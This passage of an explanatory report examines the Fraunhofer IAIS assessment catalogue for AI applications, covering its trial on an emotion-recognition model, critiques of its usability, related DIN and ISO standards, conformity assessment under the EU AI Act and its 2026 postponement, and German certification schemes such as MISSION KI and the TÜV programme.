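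For reliability, the authors required an accuracy of at least 60%, which the improved model achieved. Blurred images brought it down to 54.89%, but they accepted this because the installation can control picture quality. For fairness, they compared accuracy across groups:

- It was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men.
- It was nearly 70% for people labelled Caucasian, 67% for those labelled Asian and 62% for those labelled African-American.
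- It was above 68% up to the age of 69, but only 45.61% from 70 onwards.

They judged that the fairness criteria were met. They could not find more training images of older people, but considered this group a minor part of the film's audience. For other uses, they would require a solution. The audience is a relevant argument, but the shortage of data is a weak one, because the catalogue's rules allow a remaining risk of this kind only when conflicting objectives make it hard to avoid. The group labels are also uncertain, because the program FairFace estimated them from the images.

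The people who built the improved system judged that it passed in two dimensions. They did not have time to examine two other dimensions with a medium protection requirement, and no independent body took part, so this was an assessment and not a certification in the usual sense. It also could not establish legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and the standards for the AI Act were still incomplete.

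The authors still found the catalogue valuable during development. Its questions led them to add information about age, gender and race that the original data lacked, and answering the questions produced much of the documentation.

### Thorough but cumbersome

Autischer and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that working through the catalogue took a long time. They praise its clear distinction between the model and the surrounding software, and say its detail makes it hard to overlook anything important. But they found some questions nearly identical and lacked guidance on how to answer them. They also observed that the catalogue is used to examine documents, never the code itself, which makes it almost unusable for a project that consists only of code.

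Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues had reached a similar judgement two years earlier in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023). They called the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline they knew of, but said its size could make it cumbersome for practitioners. They worked at the University of Stuttgart, Audi and two sister institutes of Fraunhofer IAIS (IPA and IAO).

Brajovic and colleagues objected mainly to the catalogue's structure. Because it is organised by risk, a developer who wants to check the training data has to consult all six dimensions. They proposed four standardised cards instead, one each for the use case, the data, the model and its operation, which developers fill in as they reach each stage. They tried the cards on three use cases. Since they were promoting an alternative, they had a reason to stress the catalogue's faults, but the Graz researchers independently complained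 that questions about data were scattered.

The method that BITMARCK adopted is the closest thing to a response from Fraunhofer IAIS. Fink and colleagues count more than 200 criteria in the catalogue. Their documents spread the work over the development process, much as the cards do. Prepens's experience suggests this makes the work easier to manage after a difficult start. The catalogue's new edition of December 2026 also draws on the practical trials.

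When Fraunhofer IAIS announced its assurance department in February 2025, it described the catalogue as a kind of gold standard in Germany that numerous companies already used (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2025). The institute also reports more than 7,000 downloads of the German and English editions by December 2026, or a little over 100 a month since 2021.

The download figure shows interest but is weak evidence of use. One person may have downloaded both editions, and many readers may have wanted only an overview. The figure does not measure how many readers completed an assessment, how many applications failed or how many became safer. To support the term "gold standard", Fraunhofer would need to publish the number of completed assessments and at least some of their results.

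### From research to paid services

The effort these users describe is also a commercial problem, because a company may not pay for an assessment that takes its developers weeks. In June 2024, Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) announced a symposium for that autumn, "Scaling AI Assessments", where researchers and practitioners would discuss this problem. Poretschkin argued that the AI Act would require so many systems to be assessed that assessments had to become marketable, with better tools and automated procedures. The project had held a forum for German AI testers in 2023.

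In August 2024, Fraunhofer IAIS launched a service to help companies deal with the AI Act, based partly on the catalogue and the project's other results (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2024). Malms presented the service and pointed out that the new rules affected purchasing departments as well as developers. The institute set up its assurance department six months later.

These services give companies access to people who know the catalogue well, which may be the most practical way to deal with its length. They also mean that the institute earns money because its free catalogue is hard to use, and that it has less reason to publish detailed results from clients.

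It is harder to tell whether certification pays off for the companies. Fraunhofer IAIS lists the economic analyses among the project's results but gives no figures for costs, prices or demand.

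## Standards, the EU AI Act and other German testing schemes

Nobody has to use the catalogue, because it is a research institute's publication. A standard has more authority because interested parties agree on its text under the rules of a standards body, and contracts and laws can refer to it. Researchers can influence standards by joining the committees of DIN and its European and international counterparts. They can also write a DIN SPEC, a specification that a small temporary group can adopt without the broad consensus a full standard needs.

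### User circles and roadmaps

DIN's user circles come before either step. They let the project find out what companies need before anyone drafts a text, but they cannot adopt a standard. *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe* (2024), DIN's status brochure on AI standardisation, lists two circles as of April 2024, on transparency in neural networks and on foundation models. A later edition adds circles on putting the AI Act into practice and on trustworthy cloud-based AI services.

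The circles also draw new people into standards work. Between the two editions, the number of AI experts DIN had recruited rose from 247 to 316. Most of them joined temporary groups such as user circles, while the number on standing committees rose only from 63 to 72. Committee membership is the better measure of influence because the committees decide on standards. Both figures cover all of DIN's work on AI, not just the project.

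DIN sets priorities for that work in a roadmap it produces with the electrotechnical standards body DKE. The first edition came out in 2020 and was published in English as DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It had 185 authors in seven working groups, and Fraunhofer IAIS led the group on quality, conformity assessment and certification. The roadmap called for a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop reproducible, standardised test procedures.

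More than 570 experts worked on the second edition of DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2022 and in English in 2023. Testing and certification was one of its nine topics, and Poretschkin headed that working group. The roadmap identifies 122 needs, 85 of them for standards bodies to meet. Its first overarching recommendation is a cross-industry programme for conformity assessment and certification.

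### A specification for testing tools

One of those needs, number 03-05, was a set of criteria for the tools that test AI systems. It led to DIN SPEC 92006, the only published specification that can be shown to have come from the project. The business plan (DIN, 2024) names Poretschkin as initiator and Malms as head of the consortium, and the project's grant paid DIN's costs. DIN also lists specifications on explainability, uncertainty and fairness in finance, but their overlap with the project's subjects is not evidence that the project produced them.

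DIN published the plan and invited anyone interested to take part. The consortium formed on 12 April 2024, with members including TÜV AI.Lab, DEKRA Digital and the testing companies QuantPi and CertifAI. Each organisation had one vote, and decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast. DIN did not plan to publish a draft for comment. The work was supposed to take about a year, but the specification did not appear until February 2026.

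*DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) presents testing tools as a way to prove that AI systems meet standards and legal requirements. The table of contents published by DIN (2026) lists requirements for correctness, traceability, reproducibility and protection against falsified results. It also lists a "tool card", a standard description of the systems a tool can test, the data it needs and the access to the model it requires. An assessor could use the card, for instance, to avoid trying a tool that needs the model's internal values on a model that only returns answers. The scope given in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* excludes tools that check documentation and tools for testing systems relevant to occupational safety.

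This is a useful step towards comparable assessments, but weaker evidence of broad agreement. Several members sell tests or testing software, and DIN's rules did not require members to represent different interests. The list of authors omits members who voted against publication or abstained, so readers cannot tell how contested the text was.

### The BSI's criteria for cloud services

The BSI and Fraunhofer IAIS worked together in a joint working group on trustworthy AI, which Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024) describes as part of the project. In February 2021, a month before the project began, the BSI had also published AIC4, its own catalogue of criteria for AI services that companies offer through the cloud.

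AIC4 has criteria in seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. It builds on C5, the BSI's criteria for cloud security. An independent auditor checks whether the provider has suitable controls, such as a procedure for detecting and responding to bias. A type 1 report covers the design of these controls at one point in time, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Customers use the auditor's report in their own risk analysis.

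*AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (Meyer-Vitali, 2025) lists AIC4 and the Fraunhofer catalogue together as important sources, but they suit different situations. AIC4 is for cloud services, whose providers may serve hundreds of customers without knowing how each one uses the results, whereas the catalogue starts from one application and its use. Suppose the bank in the earlier credit example rents its scoring model. An AIC4 report can show that the provider checks the model for bias, but not whether the bank's cut-off treats applicants fairly, because the bank chose the cut-off.

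### Certifying an organisation

A management system is further removed from the individual product. It consists of the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to control its work. Companies have long used certified management systems for information security. In 2021, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard for AI management systems, which they published in December 2023 as ISO/IEC 42001.

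Fraunhofer IAIS examined the draft in a study of more than 60 pages, *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It compared the draft with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU expert group's ALTAI questionnaire and AIC4, using the structure of its own catalogue. Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) concluded that such a management system can be an important and appropriate step because it helps a company set up suitable processes and comply with the law, even when many suppliers are involved. The researchers also expected it to strengthen customers' and employees' trust, and recommended improvements to the draft.

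Microsoft commissioned and paid for the study. As a large AI provider, it has an interest in a standard that lets it certify its organisation once instead of certifying every product separately, though that does not make the comparison wrong. The researchers' prediction about trust was an estimate, not a measurement.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation but no minimum values for a model's performance, so a certificate does not show that a particular system is safe. The bank could appoint someone responsible for AI, assess risks regularly, document its decisions and pass the audit. Its model could still approve the two groups at very different rates, because the auditor checks that the bank has and follows a process for such questions, and the bank decides what gap is acceptable.

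There is still a good argument for examining organisations, because a product test assesses one version of a system, while a management system should also deal with the next version and with changes in the data. Poretschkin also points out that many AI applications cannot operate without accompanying processes. Fraunhofer IAIS therefore launched a service for the AI Act in 2024 that covers the organisation, its processes and the individual system, with more than 80 controls across the development process.

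### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act also requires both. The provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, needs a quality management system, and the product itself must meet requirements for risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Article 43 determines who checks this:

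- For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the development process and the monitoring match the documentation.
- For biometric systems, including emotion recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules from the Commission. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, which examines the management system and the documentation and can carry out its own tests.
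- For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure for that product. If a notified body has to examine the device, it also examines the AI.

Once a system passes the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The bank's credit model would therefore never need an outside assessor under these rules, although it controls access to an essential service. EmoPy, the emotion-recognition software in the Graz studies, is in a stricter category. Until the relevant standards exist, a provider of such software could not rely on the kind of self-assessment the researchers tried.

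Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones that a company can check. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure and report it. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so an authority that doubts this has to show why. Companies may use other methods, but then they have to justify those methods themselves.

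### What the catalogue contributes

The catalogue can still save a provider work, because its procedure produces much of what the Act's technical documentation must contain.

| Technical documentation under the Act | Matching part of the catalogue's procedure |
|---|---|
| General description and intended purpose | Profile of the application |
| Training data, design decisions and tests | Documented measures for the data, the AI component and the embedding |
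| Reasons for the choice of performance metrics | Criteria, with the developer's justification |
| Risk management | Risk analysis, objectives and assessment of the remaining risks |
| Monitoring after the product goes on sale | Measures for operation and control of dynamics |

A provider would have to add other items, including the instructions for use, a list of the standards it applied and the declaration of conformity.

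A positive verdict under the catalogue gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. The catalogue also lets an assessor skip a dimension with a low protection requirement, as the Graz researchers did with transparency and security, whereas the Act's requirements apply to every high-risk system. The provider of such a system would still have to write instructions for users and protect the system against attacks.

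### The position in late 2026

These rules were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) cite delayed standards and the late development of national conformity assessment as reasons why compliance had cost more than expected. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the rules apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

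Other parts of the Act did take effect in August. In *EU AI Act*, Wolf-Klein tells companies that transparency duties now apply and enforcement is beginning.

The regulation also lets more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this in exceptional cases for providers of high-risk systems. The new version extends the permission to companies that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI, under the same strict safeguards. This matters for the catalogue's fairness criteria because an assessor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The Graz researchers, for example, had to use a program to estimate people's ethnicity from their faces.

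Some standards are now finished or nearly so:

- EN 18286 covers the quality management system that the Act requires. DIN (2026) published the German draft in February, and the data protection blog Dr. Datenschutz, in *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, reports that the final version followed in the summer.
- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The draft for its adoption as a European standard, published by DIN (2026), dates from 24 July.

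Both concern organisations. EN 18286 can give a presumption of compliance only after the Official Journal has cited it, and then only for the management system. A provider would still need other standards, or its own justification, to show that its model is accurate and robust enough.

Germany was also late. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the Bundestag's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from 22 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Law Gazette six days later. The Bundesregierung's draft, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), gave the main supervisory role to the Federal Network Agency, which otherwise regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy. Existing product authorities would supervise AI in the products they already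 oversee, and the financial regulator BaFin would supervise systems such as the bank's credit model. The draft also planned 13 new posts at the BSI.

### The new edition and the planned laboratories

According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the December 2026 edition of the catalogue explains in detail how its dimensions and criteria relate to the requirements of the final AI Act. This should make it easier for developers who have worked through the fairness criteria, for instance, to see which legal requirements they already have evidence for. The comparison cannot show whether that evidence is sufficient, and may need revision as further European standards appear.

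Fraunhofer IAIS also describes the catalogue as a way to put the harmonised standards into practice, but this is still mostly an aim because important standards are unfinished.

The new edition comes with a white paper on conformity assessment from companies' point of view. The subject is well chosen, because most providers of high-risk systems will have to assess their own systems.

The partners also want their criteria, tools and platform to serve as the basis for future laboratories. The German term covers both test laboratories, which examine systems, and regulatory sandboxes (*Reallabore*), where a company can develop and try out a system under an authority's supervision before it goes on sale. The AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, and the government's draft law included money for the Federal Network Agency to run one. A laboratory based on the project's platform could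 give small companies access to tools they could not build themselves, but it would need funding and an operator.

DIN and DKE are trying to connect such work. In September 2024, a new group on AI testing presented a plan to feed machine-readable standards and an AI model into a shared data space and carry out the conformity assessment there. The presentation by DIN (2024) lists Zertifizierte KI and MISSION KI, another publicly funded German initiative, among the existing solutions to build on.

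### MISSION KI and the TÜV certificate

The federal ministry for digital affairs and transport and the engineering academy acatech commissioned MISSION KI, which began in November 2023. The partners were Fraunhofer IAIS, the technology association VDE, the consultancy PwC, TÜV AI Lab, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. According to VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), the planned seal would also cover systems outside the high-risk category, for which the law requires little beyond transparency. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Poretschkin names the catalogue as one basis for the work.

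The TÜV organisations, Germany's best-known technical inspection companies, chose to offer certificates for AI. Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) reported the plan on 7 September. On 26 November, their association, TÜV-Verband, announced that its members' first joint programme for certifying AI would enter regular operation in 2027. Its *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege.

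| | Zertifizierte KI | MISSION KI | TÜV programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop criteria, methods and tools for comparable tests | Establish a voluntary quality standard | Give companies independent proof of quality and safety |
| Systems covered | Applications based on machine learning | AI products, including those that are not high-risk | AI systems in their actual use |
| Who assesses | The developer or an outsider | The provider documents its measures, with a testing portal for support | TÜV organisations |
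| What the user receives | A free catalogue and a method for reaching a verdict | A test report | A certificate |

According to VDE's *MISSION KI*, the MISSION KI report shows how far a system meets the quality requirements and where its provider could improve it. This is more informative than a simple pass. VDE expects the report to help start-ups in tenders and let public buyers compare products. A buyer should still ask who carried out the assessment.

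The TÜV programme provides an outside examiner and, like the catalogue, assesses a system in its context of use. In support of the programme, the association cites its own survey, in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. The survey is evidence of demand, though it comes from organisations that sell certificates, and it does not show whether certified systems are safer.

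The schemes are also not fully independent of one another, because Fraunhofer IAIS, CertifAI and the TÜV organisations' AI laboratory all took part in both MISSION KI and the consortium for DIN SPEC 92006. This overlap should make it easier to agree on common criteria, but similar criteria in the two schemes do not show that separate experts agree.

None of the three can replace the conformity assessment required by the AI Act. This could matter for a TÜV customer such as the police, because the Act treats several uses of AI in law enforcement as high-risk. For those systems, the provider would have to complete the assessment even if the police already had a voluntary certificate.
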